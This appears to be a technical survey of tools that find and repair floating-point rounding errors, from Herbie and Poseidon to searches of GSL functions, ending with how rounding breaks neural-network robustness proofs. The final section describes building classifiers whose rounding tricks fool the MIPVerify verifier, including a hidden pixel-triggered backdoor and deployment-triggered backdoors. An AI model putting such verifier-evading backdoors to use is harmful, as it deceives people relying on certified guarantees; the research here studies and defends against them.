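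Since version 2.0, Herbie has normally returned several programs with different trade-offs between speed and accuracy, according to its release notes. Its reports have also given accuracy as a percentage instead of bits of error since that release. In double precision, 16 bits of error out of 64 count as 75% accurate. The result of √(x + 1) − √x at 10¹⁴, which has 45.3 bits of error, is 29% accurate by this measure.

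The fastest accurate program depends on the machine and the library. Saiki and colleagues built Chassis, which extends Herbie's method with a description of the target's operations, including the speed and accuracy of each. For instance, Intel's AVX instructions include a reciprocal that is much faster than division but less accurate. Chassis puts exact formulas and machine operations into the same e-graph, so it can replace x / y with x times the fast reciprocal of y when the user accepts the lower accuracy.

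In tests on 547 expressions and nine targets, Chassis produced programs up to twice as fast as Herbie's at equal accuracy, although the gap was only a few percent on targets with few operations to choose from. Herbie sometimes found the faster program when accuracy had to be very high. Chassis also beat the ordinary compiler Clang, but the size of that advantage is unclear because the paper's abstract gives a factor of 3.5 and its introduction gives 8.9.

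The newest version on Herbie's project page is 2.3, which searches all candidate programs in parallel instead of picking one at a time. Coding agents wrote most of the new code. According to the release notes, Herbie itself runs about 7% faster than version 2.2 on 563 benchmarks, and its output is about 9% better on a combined measure of speed and accuracy. The improvement in accuracy alone cannot be determined from that figure.

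### How the sample decides what counts as better

Herbie ranks programs by their average error over the sampled inputs. Each valid double is equally likely to be sampled, and Herbie's *What is Error?* points out that there are as many doubles between ½ and 1 as between 1 and 2. Most of the sampled inputs are therefore much larger or smaller in magnitude than the numbers people usually compute with. Only 0.65% of the non-negative doubles lie between 0.01 and 100. A sample of 256 contains one or two of them on average, and nearly one sample in five contains none.

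A deliberately bad replacement for √(x + 1) − √x shows the effect:

- if x < 1, return 1;
- otherwise, return 0.5 / √x.

The first line is correct to the last bit when x is below about 10⁻³², because both the square root of x and the change in √(x + 1) are then too small to matter. The second is correct to the last bit when x is above about 10¹⁵. These two regions contain more than nine tenths of the non-negative doubles. The original expression returns 0 for nearly half of them, since x + 1 rounds to x above about 10¹⁶. Adding up the errors at each power of two gives these approximate averages:

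| Inputs | Original expression | Bad replacement |
|---|---|---|
| All non-negative doubles | 30 bits (53% accurate) | 2 bits (97% accurate) |
| 0.01 to 100 | 2 bits (97% accurate) | 49 bits (23% accurate) |

Between 0.01 and 100, every result of the replacement has a significant error. At x = 0.5, it returns 1, while the exact value is 0.518. A user working in this range would be much better off with the original, even though the replacement scores much better over all doubles. Herbie finds the accurate rewrite for this expression and would reject the bad one, but for a harder expression it may have no accurate rewrite to choose instead.

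Herbie's published program for the quadratic formula has a fault of this kind. Take a = b = 10¹³⁰ and c = −10¹³⁰, which gives x² + x − 1 = 0 multiplied by a large constant. The correct root is −1.618, and the original formula finds it because b² and 4ac are both far below the overflow limit. The rewritten program takes its third branch and returns −b/a + c/b = −2, which is 24% off. That branch uses a series that is accurate only when 4ac is much smaller in magnitude than b². Random bit patterns usually meet this condition when b is huge, because they seldom give all three coefficients similar sizes.

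The rule for adding branches makes small ranges even less important. In the 2015 design, Herbie added a branch only if it lowered the average error by at least one bit. No input can have more than 64 bits of error, so correcting a range that holds less than 1/64 of the sample lowers the average by less than one bit. Herbie would therefore never add a branch for such a range alone, even if every result in it were wrong.

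Branches also fall short of the best possible choice on ordinary samples. *Testing the Regime Functionality of Herbie* compares them with an ideal selector that picks the most accurate candidate for each input. For a compound-interest formula, the average error was 28.3 bits without branches, 16.7 with Herbie's branches and 10.9 with the ideal selector. On the benchmarks where branches could gain more than one bit of accuracy, Herbie achieved about two thirds of the possible gain.

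Herbie may also suggest a program for its speed, and such a program can score well on average yet have large errors on some inputs. In *Herbie*, a Hacker News discussion started by summarity, a user reported that Herbie suggested replacing √(x + 1) with the constant 1, which it rated 67.5% accurate and 5.6 times as fast. The rating is correct by Herbie's measure, because about 63% of the valid doubles are so close to zero that 1 is the correctly rounded answer. At x = 3, however, the constant is half the correct value of 2.

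Very narrow faults almost never affect the score. For x² − 2, only about 700 doubles around √2 have a significant error, so a sample of 256 bit patterns is very unlikely to include one.

### Choosing the range

The developers' remedy is a precondition, which restricts the inputs Herbie samples. With the precondition 0.01 ≤ x ≤ 100, Herbie would sample only that range and rank the two square-root programs as in the second row of the table. Its documentation also recommends preconditions for rare errors. A user who has seen a bad result can restrict sampling to inputs near the one that produced it. The input searches in the earlier sections can therefore help by finding inputs with large errors that Herbie's own sampling misses.

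A precondition also helps when few inputs are valid. The expression arccos(1000 + x) is defined only for x between −1001 and −999, or about one double in a million. Herbie's *Common Errors and Warnings* suggests stating the range in such cases. *An Interval Arithmetic for Robust Error Estimation* describes how Herbie can also find valid inputs by using intervals to discard invalid regions.

Users often don't know the range of a variable deep inside a program. Poseidon, a tool built into the LLVM compiler, measures it. Qian, Sathia and colleagues (2024), in *Poseidon*, explain the method in a talk:

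1. The compiler adds code that records the smallest and largest value of each floating-point quantity, and how strongly each one affects the final result.
2. The user runs this version on a small example.
3. Poseidon extracts expressions from the program and passes them to Herbie, with the recorded ranges as preconditions. It also tries lower precision for some operations.
4. It estimates how much each change would add to the error of the final result and to the running time, and chooses the combination with the least error within a time budget.

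The gains were modest on 46 small functions. Running time fell by 3.8% on average when the user allowed a relative error of 0.0001%, and by 9.4% when the user allowed 10%. Accuracy improved by up to five bits, but by only 0.23 bits on average.

The group's results on larger programs, presented in February 2026 at the compiler conference CGO, are better. *Thinking Fast and Correct* (Qian, Sathia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program for differentiating quaternions ran 1.46 times as fast with a relative error of 10⁻⁷. On LULESH, a fluid-dynamics program that the US Department of Energy uses as a test case, Poseidon improved the accuracy until the output exactly matched that of a 512-bit run, with little slowdown. A later abstract, *Poseidon* (2026), describes this result more cautiously as the best accuracy that double precision allows.

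Poseidon's ranges are only as representative as the run that produced them. If x stays between 1 and 9 in the small example but reaches 10¹⁴ in the full simulation, the recorded range will give Herbie no reason to rewrite √(x + 1) − √x.

### Finding the expression in a large program

Herbie works on single expressions, and in a large program the inaccurate one may be hard to find. Herbgrind, a sister project presented in 2018, runs the whole program with shadow execution, traces errors to their root causes, and extracts the inaccurate expressions. A programmer can then give those expressions to Herbie.

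Herbgrind checks a program only on the inputs used in a run, so it can't report an error that the run doesn't trigger. Because shadow execution is slow, trying many inputs takes a long time. Herbgrind is most useful once a search or a user has found an input that gives a bad result.

### Errors that rewriting cannot repair

Some expressions have an accurate form that Herbie's rules don't reach. Regehr, Briles and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning*, give two from the map-projection library PROJ:

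2 arctan(eˣ) − π/2 and log(tan(π/4 + x/2))

Both expressions are inaccurate near zero, and Herbie finds no good replacement for either. Yet the first equals arctan(sinh x) and, for x between −π/2 and π/2, the second equals arsinh(tan x). Neither of these forms has a cancellation near zero. Regehr and colleagues built GrowLibm, a tool that identifies recurring expressions for which a specialist should write a library function. With two such functions, the accuracy of one PROJ calculation rose from 56.0% to 93.5%.

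Rewriting cannot help when the problem is sensitive, as with the logarithm of a measurement close to 1. The square-root example can be repaired because its condition number never exceeds ½, so the problem is not sensitive.

Long loops are difficult for Herbie because error can accumulate even when every operation is correctly rounded. Panchekha and colleagues left this problem to future work. In the single-precision counter that stops at 16,777,216, each addition returns the correctly rounded sum, so Herbie would find an error of at most half an ulp in total + 1 and have nothing to improve.

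The usual fix for such a sum is Kahan summation. For a new total t, an old total s and a term y, its correction is (t − s) − y. Over the real numbers this is zero, because t is s + y. Herbie treats its input as a real-number formula, so its simplification rules would delete the correction. They would also turn the rounding trick in exp, (x + n) − n, into x. Herbie is therefore unsafe for code that relies on rounding.

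Rewriting also does not remove discretization error, which comes from replacing continuous change with finite steps. Suppose a simulator drops an object from rest under a gravity of 9.8 m/s² and updates it every 0.1 seconds, first moving it at its current speed and then increasing the speed. After one second the simulated object has fallen 4.41 metres, but the exact distance is 4.9 metres. The same calculation with unlimited precision also gives 4.41, so Herbie would rate the update formulas as accurate.

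## What a search can miss and what its findings prove

An input with a large error proves that the program's maximum error is at least that large, provided the reference value is correct. The tester must also record the input exactly, which for a double takes up to 17 significant digits, and repeat the run on the same version of the program. A search that finds no large error does not prove that the maximum is small.

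Static analysis supplies an upper bound, so the two methods together enclose the true maximum:

largest error found ≤ true maximum error ≤ proven upper bound

The program fails the requirement if the search finds an error larger than the user can tolerate, and meets it if the upper bound on the error is within that tolerance. Otherwise, these two results don't show whether the program meets the requirement.

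### The gap between the bounds

Chiang and colleagues tried static analysis on small programs, one of which adds eight doubles between 1 and 2, one at a time. Gappa proved that the program's relative error is at most 7.75 × 10⁻¹⁶. This bound is about seven times the largest relative error of a single operation, and the program performs seven additions that can round.

It is possible to construct a bad input for this program by hand. The trick is to choose numbers that make every sum fall exactly halfway between two doubles and round down:

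| Number added | Exact sum | Rounded sum | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 + 2⁻⁵² | 2 + 2⁻⁵² | 2 | 2⁻⁵² |
| 1 + 2⁻⁵² | 3 + 2⁻⁵² | 3 | 2⁻⁵² |
| 1 + 2⁻⁵¹, four times | 4, 5, 6 and 7, each + 2⁻⁵¹ | 4, 5, 6 and 7 | 2⁻⁵¹ each time |
| 1 + 2⁻⁵⁰ | 8 + 2⁻⁵⁰ | 8 | 2⁻⁵⁰ |

The losses add up to 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the relative error is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁶. The true maximum therefore lies between that value and 7.75 × 10⁻¹⁶, a range narrow enough for nearly any purpose.

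The gap can be far wider in a real program. For the combustion routine that Chiang and colleagues used to test S3FP, Gappa gave an upper bound of 7.3 × 10⁹ on the relative error. The largest error their search found was 6.0, about a billionth of that bound. Much of the excess comes from Gappa's estimate that the output lies between −9 × 10¹⁰ and 9 × 10¹⁰. A manual calculation showed that the output stays between −900,000 and 900,000.

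The comparison is rough because the paper does not show that the analysis and the search used the same precision and number of inputs. They may not have, since the tool SmartFloat bounded the same routine's relative error at 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹, and an input with an error of 6.0 would refute that bound if both figures described the same calculation. SmartFloat's bound is probably for double precision, while the search tested single-precision code.

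An exact constraint solver computed the correct output range for this routine, but it ran for an hour without bounding the relative error. It also timed out on the sum of eight numbers.

Proofs about software need upper bounds on the error, even if those bounds are loose. Chiang and colleagues mention a project that proved aircraft keep a safe distance from each other, then used Gappa to extend the proofs to floating-point code. If a bound is much too high, such a proof can fail even though the code is safe. A search can help by finding a large error, which confirms that the bound reflects a real problem.

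Static analysis usually gives one bound for all values of a variable, so it does not show which values cause large errors. *A Step Function Abstract Domain for Granular Floating Point Error Analysis* (2024) presents a method that instead describes the error as a function of the variable's value. Such a description could guide a search toward values where the error may be large.

### How close searches come to a known maximum

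Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how close their genetic algorithm came to the true maximum errors of the GSL functions. To evaluate a search, they suggest testing it on programs whose maximum error is known from an exhaustive search, or planting faults of known size in a program and checking whether the search finds them.

Few of the tools in the earlier sections have been tested against known maxima, though Zimmermann's exhaustive tests of single-precision functions could supply them. The matrix searches offer some evidence of how close a search can get. Higham's search for large growth factors came within 1% of a known maximum. Gould's best result for 10 by 10 matrices was about 4% below the one that Edelman and Urschel found three decades later.

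The largest errors found in GSL functions have risen too. For the Clausen function, the input found by the genetic algorithm gave a relative error of 3.7% when checked against mpmath. In tests by Yi and colleagues, FPCC found an error of 66% and ATOMU found one of 101%. Those tests used GSL 2.5, while the genetic algorithm searched version 1.16, so a change in the code might explain part of the increase. Either way, the maximum error reported by one tool is a poor estimate of the true maximum.

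### What an empty search shows

Random testing supports a limited statistical claim. If a share p of the inputs is bad, the probability that n independent draws all miss them is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

After a million draws without a large error, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than three inputs in a million are bad. This doesn't limit how large the errors on those inputs can be. In the earlier example of x² − 2, where fewer than one input in six trillion is bad, a million draws would have a 99.99998% chance of missing every bad input. A 95% chance of finding one would require about 18 trillion draws.

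A serious objection to random testing for rounding errors is that when a program passes, the test has mostly confirmed that bad inputs are rare, which the tester already expected.

Guided search avoids the objection when the error, or a condition number, rises towards the bad inputs. The search then needs luck only to find a point where the rise is detectable, as in the earlier x² − y example. But guided search gives up the statistical claim, because each new sample depends on the previous ones. If it finds no bad inputs, that does not even show that they are rare.

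An empty result can still be evidence that a program has no significant error if the tool has a good record on similar programs. Suppose that half of such programs have a significant error, and that the tool finds it in 90% of those. If the tool finds nothing in a new program, the chance that the program has a significant error falls from one in two to one in eleven. The 90% is hard to measure, because someone must first find the errors by other means.

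Yi and colleagues tried to measure what FPCC misses by rerunning it with 100 times as many samples on the 46 GSL functions in which it had found nothing. It again found nothing, and they concluded that FPCC produces no false negatives. This conclusion is too strong, because taking more samples can find errors that a coarse search skipped but not errors that the search's objective doesn't register, such as the one in cos x − cos 2x.

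Repeated runs can show that a single run is incomplete. In the 100 runs of MGDE described earlier, the worst run missed at least 13 bugs that the best run found.

### The derivative of the Airy function

Three papers give apparently contradictory results for one GSL function, the derivative of the Airy function Ai:

| Paper | Tool | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | LSGA | FPDebug | relative error of 1.5 million |
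| Yi and colleagues | FPCC | mpmath | 10 inputs with significant errors, the largest 4.3 |
| Tan and colleagues | FPCC | mpmath | nothing between −100 and 100, even with about 100 times the running time |

The error of 1.5 million was one of FPDebug's false alarms. The published figures imply that GSL returned a value with a magnitude of about 1.35, while FPDebug's reference value was close to zero. GSL had estimated its absolute error at 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, or a relative error of about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The later check against mpmath found an error of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is within GSL's estimate.

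The two results for FPCC are harder to reconcile. Tan and colleagues used the same set of functions as Yi and colleagues, and so probably the same GSL version, but different input ranges. For x below −1, GSL computes the derivative as an amplitude times the cosine of an angle whose size grows roughly as ⅔|x|^1.5. At x = −10⁹ the angle is about 2 × 10¹³, where adjacent doubles are 0.004 apart. Rounding can therefore shift the angle by 0.002 radians, which is enough to cause a significant error at many inputs, so large errors are easy to find far from zero.

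Between −100 and 100, large relative errors occur only very close to the zeros of the derivative. One of these zeros is near x = −3.2482, where the derivative changes by about 1.36 per unit of x. If GSL's absolute error there is about 10⁻¹⁶, the relative error exceeds 0.1% only in a region about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ wide. FPCC tried about 2,860 inputs between −100 and 100, about 0.07 apart on average.

Both papers can be right, because FPCC's ten inputs were probably large negative numbers outside this interval. Tan and colleagues also list no FPCC inputs for this function over the full range, but they filtered inputs by GSL's own error estimates, which would have removed most large negative ones.

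FPCC found no significant errors in the interval, although some exist there, and running it 100 times longer did not help. Tan and colleagues started Newton's method from 2,000 evenly spaced points between −100 and 100, and 953 of them led to an input with a significant error. FPCC's empty search therefore did not show that the function was free of such errors.

### Why the rankings of tools disagree

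Binary guided random testing (BGRT) clearly won its developers' own comparison, but a year later it did badly on the six textbook programs that Zou and colleagues used. On one of them, Root, BGRT's highest relative error was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the genetic algorithm reported 8.1 × 10⁷⁶.

The tests differed in almost every respect:

| Comparison | Programs | Input ranges | Budget per search | Best tool |
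|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | 8 routines, up to 1.44 million inputs | mostly −100 to 100 | one hour, or up to a million runs | BGRT |
| Zou and colleagues | 154 GSL functions, 1 to 4 inputs | all doubles | 200 runs | LSGA |
| Yi and colleagues | 88 GSL functions, 1 input | all doubles | under half a second on average | FPCC |
| Tan and colleagues | the same 88, without inputs that GSL flags | all doubles | under a tenth of a second on average | MGDE |

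The input range matters most for BGRT, because BGRT halves ranges by value. If the range covers all doubles, BGRT must halve it more than a thousand times to reach numbers around 1. Zou and colleagues don't state which ranges they gave BGRT for the six programs. They also don't say whether BGRT kept its usual minimum value for the denominator, which would give low scores to inputs with tiny exact results. Their own figure of 8.1 × 10⁷⁶ came from FPDebug, so it needs an independent check.

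Comparing tools after 200 runs favors those that find large errors quickly. Zou and colleagues justify this limit on the grounds that a real program can take thousands of times as long to run as a library function. That is reasonable, but a different tool might lead after a million runs.

Results can vary widely from trial to trial, even with everything else fixed. When Chiang and colleagues searched for large absolute errors in LU decomposition of a 32 by 32 matrix, the largest error BGRT found was 0.00035 in one trial and 1.24 in the other. Unguided search found a larger error than BGRT in the first trial and a much smaller one in the second. The best tool also depended on the program. Iterated local search did best in only five of the 48 experiments, but all five were among the six on the Fourier transform.

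A statistical test can show that one search method's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the errors were measured correctly. The genetic algorithm found a larger error than random search in 127 GSL functions and a smaller one in 12, and the probability of such a lopsided result by chance is below 10⁻²¹. However, FPDebug measured the errors for both methods, so part of the genetic algorithm's lead could come from being better at finding inputs on which FPDebug fails.

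The ranking also depends on what the researchers measure. FPCC found larger relative errors than ATOMU in 34 of the 42 faulty functions, although both tools reached the same 43 faulty places in the code. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, FPCC found more error-inducing inputs than MGDE but fewer bugs. For one branch of the Lambert W function, FPCC reported 62 inputs and MGDE reported two, and all led to the same bug. Counting bugs is more useful to a developer repairing the code, while a user who wants to know which inputs to avoid may prefer the longer list.

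The filter in that comparison uses GSL's error estimates, which Tan and colleagues describe as relative but Zou and colleagues describe as absolute. If they are absolute, a threshold of 10⁻⁶ can remove large results that are accurate and keep tiny ones that are inaccurate. For example, it would remove a result of 10¹² with an estimated error of 10⁻⁴, although that result is correct to 16 digits.

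### Which errors matter to users

Errors close to a zero of the function matter mainly to users whose input is exact, as in a program that locates the zeros. If a user instead measures x near −3.2482 with a relative error of 10⁻¹⁰, the measurement error changes the derivative of the Airy function by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is millions of times larger than GSL's rounding error there.

Sometimes a repair takes so little work that it is worth making anyway. At x = 0.7745966692414834, GSL's function for the third Legendre polynomial computes 5x² − 3 as exactly zero, a relative error of 100%. Yi and colleagues suggest using a fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds but rounds only once, at the end. This avoids the rounding error that the subtraction exposes.

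Other errors occur at inputs that hardly anyone supplies. GSL's cosine returns −∞ at 8.1 × 10⁵⁰. Doubles of that size are about 1.7 × 10³⁵ apart, so a measured angle that large would contain no information about its position within a turn. Yi and colleagues treat inputs between −2⁸⁸ and 2⁸⁸, or about ±3 × 10²⁶, as the usual range in scientific computing, because it covers almost all physical constants.

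The same fault begins at a much more ordinary value, about 823,550 radians or 131,072 turns. A program that tracks the total angle of a shaft spinning at 3,000 revolutions per minute would pass that limit after 44 minutes.

A small error can also matter when a check depends on the inaccurate value. The digamma function, which GSL calls psi, has no value at negative whole numbers. To detect them, GSL tests whether the computed sin(πx) is smaller than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴. Because the program stores π inexactly, the computed sine at x = −100 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in size. This error is negligible relative to the sine's usual size, but it makes the function return a number when it should report an invalid input.

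### How maintainers responded

Zou and colleagues reported all 18 of their potential bugs to GSL's developers and had received no reply when they published. They suspected that only one programmer was still maintaining the library. Since 16 of the 18 were later judged false alarms, the reports would mostly have wasted that programmer's time.

Accurate reports did not always get a fault fixed. According to Yi and colleagues, a user reported the angle-reduction fault in a spherical Bessel function in April 2012, but nobody traced it to its source until August 2015. They still found the fault in 12 functions of GSL 2.5, including sine and cosine.

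At least one function, the spherical Bessel function j₁, seems to have improved. In version 1.16, its relative error was above 100% for about 7.5% of all doubles. In version 2.5, FPCC found only four inputs with significant errors, none above about 3%. FPCC would almost certainly have found a fault as widespread as the old one, so the developers had probably fixed it.

Maintainers have responded better to reports that included a replacement formula, such as the patches from Herbie that Math.js accepted. A maintainer can check such a patch directly. If a report gives only an input with a large error, the maintainer still has to decide whether the reference result is right, whether anyone uses such inputs, and how to fix the code.

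## Rounding errors that invalidate proofs about neural networks

A proof covers every input, including those a search would miss, but only under the arithmetic it assumes. Researchers have searched for inputs that violate proven guarantees about neural networks, and have found some.

Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which compute a score for each possible label and return the label with the highest score. Tiny changes to an image can change the label, so researchers build verifiers, programs that try to prove that no change within a given distance ε alters the label. The margin is the score of the original label minus the highest other score, and the guarantee holds if the margin stays positive for every image within ε of the original.

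Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the guarantee or finds a counterexample. MIPVerify, a complete verifier from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), turns the question into an optimization problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. Incomplete verifiers are faster but use conservative bounds, so they fail to prove some true guarantees.

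Most verifiers treat the network as a formula over the real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding can then cause problems both when the deployed network runs and when the verifier does its own calculation.

### A two-neuron example

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and many networks then replace a negative result with zero. Suppose a network takes a number x between 0 and 1 and has two neurons:

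a = max(0, x + 10¹⁷)
b = max(0, a − 10¹⁷)

It answers "yes" if the score b − 0.5 is positive and "no" otherwise. For x = 0.8:

| | Real arithmetic | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10¹⁷ + 0.8 | 10¹⁷ |
| b | 0.8 | 0 |
| Score | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Doubles near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so adding x to the constant leaves it unchanged. In real arithmetic, the score is at least 0.1 for every x between 0.6 and 1. A verifier can therefore prove that the answer is "yes" throughout that range, but the deployed network answers "no" for every x in it.

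A verifier that works in double precision can make the same mistake. Since x + 10¹⁷ is never negative, the first max has no effect, and the verifier can merge the two neurons into one whose constant is 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ = 0. Merging changes the order of the additions, so the merged neuron returns x. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) notes that verifiers typically merge neurons this way to save time.

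### Violations in ordinary trained networks

Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify's guarantees for two small classifiers, one for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and one for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They had trained both to resist small changes but had not tampered with them. For most test images the margin is far larger than any rounding error, so the search first constructs an image at the edge of the guarantee:

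1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove the guarantee. Changing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would make the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image within the allowed distance that has the smallest margin.
3. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that image, and keep those that lower the margin the network computes. Repeat up to 1,000 times.

The third step works because rounding makes the computed margin jump irregularly when a pixel changes slightly. The researchers ran the search on 32 images per dataset and five routines for convolution, the operation that slides small filters across an image. It found a violation in 82 of the 320 cases:

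| Convolution routine | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd routine is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. Each network's weights were the same in every row, so whether the search found a counterexample to a guarantee depended on the choice of routine, which MIPVerify does not model.

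The rate of 82 in 320 applies only to images built to lie at the edge. Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the MNIST images. It proved the guarantee for 29 of the 32 original images and none of the darkened ones, so its conservative bounds excluded the cases where rounding mattered.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, started from unmodified test images. Their search moves an image straight towards the point where its label changes, then tries neighbouring floating-point values of the change. They began with linear classifiers, which have an exact formula for the largest safe distance:

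R = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

Here w holds the weights, b is a constant and ‖w‖ is the length of w. On random classifiers with many inputs, the search found a violation about half the time. This rate depends heavily on how the size of a change is measured, because rounding can make a change slightly larger than R appear to be within it. With a guaranteed upper bound on the size, the rate fell to about 5%. For linear classifiers trained on pairs of MNIST digits, the highest rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%.

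For neural networks they reported only the laxer measure. They found a nearby image with a different label for each test image, computed the distance between the two, and asked a verifier whether that distance was safe. The correct answer is no, unless the computed distance came out slightly too small. The verifiers nevertheless often answered yes:

| Network | Verifier | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
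| 100 hidden neurons, trained normally | Mixed-integer solver | 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) |
| 100 hidden neurons, positive weights only | Mixed-integer solver | 5,108 of 8,406 (60.8%) |
| One hidden neuron, positive weights only | β-CROWN | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) |

The first row is the most relevant to ordinary use. But the search moved in steps of 10⁻⁵ and stopped when the label changed, so the verifier's safe distance was probably only slightly too large.

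Jin and colleagues also attacked randomized smoothing, which labels an image by a vote over many noisy copies and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Their attacks succeeded up to 21% of the time on MNIST, although the guarantee's stated chance of failure was 0.1%. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) adds that the computer also rounds the random noise, and proposes a procedure that accounts for these errors.

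All these violations lie at the very edge of what the verifier had proved. To find out whether rounding matters at the distances people actually verify, Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that uses exact fractions, so its own calculation has no rounding error. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance, and certifies an image if

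margin at x > L × ε

L usually overstates the true change, but this slack was not enough to absorb the rounding errors of three networks running in single precision. A search that could construct its own images found violations in all three, at distances between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray also searched at the standard distances for these networks, which are between 0.141 and 0.3, starting from real test images and allowing only ordinary 8-bit pixel values. He found no violation there.

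A search that finds nothing proves little by itself, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most test images pass the check by a wide margin, which explains the result. The practical risk is therefore small for a user who trained the network and wants protection at ordinary distances, but a user who accepts a network from someone else cannot assume that its rounding errors are small.

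### Errors built in on purpose

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a small network that gives the correct answer while MIPVerify gets it wrong. When the input is below 0.5, one of its neurons computes

ω − ω + 1

where ω is larger than 2⁵³. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solver inside MIPVerify may add the numbers in a different order, and if it computes ω + 1 first, the 1 disappears and the result is 0. The network's answer changes at 0.5, but MIPVerify reported that no input between 0 and 1 changes it. The researchers tried 500 versions of the network with 17 values of ω each and three different solvers, and MIPVerify was wrong every time.

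Because a weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to notice, the researchers replaced it with a product of weights over 20 or 50 layers. For ω = 2⁵⁴, the average weight is about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. This version still misled MIPVerify with all three solvers in at least 92% of cases, and in every case for larger ω.

They then used the trick as a switch for a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network moves its answer to the next digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. MIPVerify checked changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, which is enough to turn on the backdoor for any image. Every test image was therefore vulnerable, but MIPVerify reported that only 4.38% were, the same figure as for the original network.

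As a defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion before verification. The two copies of ω then no longer cancel. With ω = 10¹⁷, they leave a remainder of magnitude about 10⁸, so the lost 1 no longer determines whether the neuron is active. The remainder is negative in about half of the altered networks, which turns the backdoor off permanently. In one network where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The researchers expect other numerical attacks would get past this defence.

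Incomplete verifiers are also vulnerable to this kind of attack. Jia and Rinard built a network with one score fixed at 10⁻⁷ and another whose maximum in real arithmetic is exactly 0. CROWN proved that the answer never changes. A rounding error larger than 10⁻⁷ reverses the order of the scores, and the search found inputs that cause such an error for all five convolution routines.

Murray put the idea of the two-neuron example into full-sized classifiers. He added a large constant to every neuron of the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next layer. The Lipschitz constants do not depend on added constants, so the certifier noticed nothing. But single-precision numbers near a million are 0.06 apart, and the network's rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude. The search that had found nothing before now succeeded at the standard distances:

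| Network | Added constant | Violated certificates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 370 (7.9%) |

These counts are lower bounds because the search is incomplete. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

An attacker can also build a backdoor that is triggered by the deployment environment. Murray cites work on backdoors that activate only under a particular summation order or precision. A network with such a backdoor can behave correctly on the machine where someone verifies it and wrongly on the one where it runs.

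### Rounding outward

The simplest remedy is to claim a slightly smaller guarantee than the one proved, such as 0.09999 instead of 0.1. Jia and Rinard warn that this gives no assurance, because the error can be larger than the reduction. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose computed safe distance was wrong by up to about 1,000. The distance was above 10¹⁶, so the relative error was tiny, but no fixed reduction works for numbers of every size.

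Interval arithmetic, with bounds rounded outward as in Rival, gives the amount to subtract. The verifier reports the lower end of the final interval as the safe distance. When Jin and colleagues did this for their random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell to zero. They did not test this method on neural networks.

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that limits the computation needed to check functions that prove a system's trajectories converge. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can reject a candidate function, but only outward-rounded bounds can accept one. The verifier relies on round-to-nearest double precision and on MPFR's rounding, and separate checks test these assumptions. It treats the stored parameters as exact real numbers, so it accounts for rounding errors in its own calculation but not in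 a later program that evaluates the same function.

Other verifiers also account for rounding in the network itself. ERAN, from ETH Zürich, for example, adds an allowance for rounding to every product in its analysis. In Murray's tests, these allowances didn't reduce what ERAN could prove in double precision. In single precision, they compounded from layer to layer until ERAN could prove almost nothing on four of five networks.

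### Proving a margin larger than the error

Murray's own method adds one term to the Lipschitz check:

margin at x > L × ε + E

E is an upper bound on how much rounding can change the margins, both at x and at every other image within ε. He calculates E from the sizes of the weights and inputs, and can tighten it by running the network in double precision before deployment. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method both classified correctly and proved safe:

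| Network | ERAN, no rounding | ERAN, single precision | Lipschitz, no rounding | Lipschitz with E | Lipschitz with tightened E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 90.46 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 0.02 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 0.02 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 0.00 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.00 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

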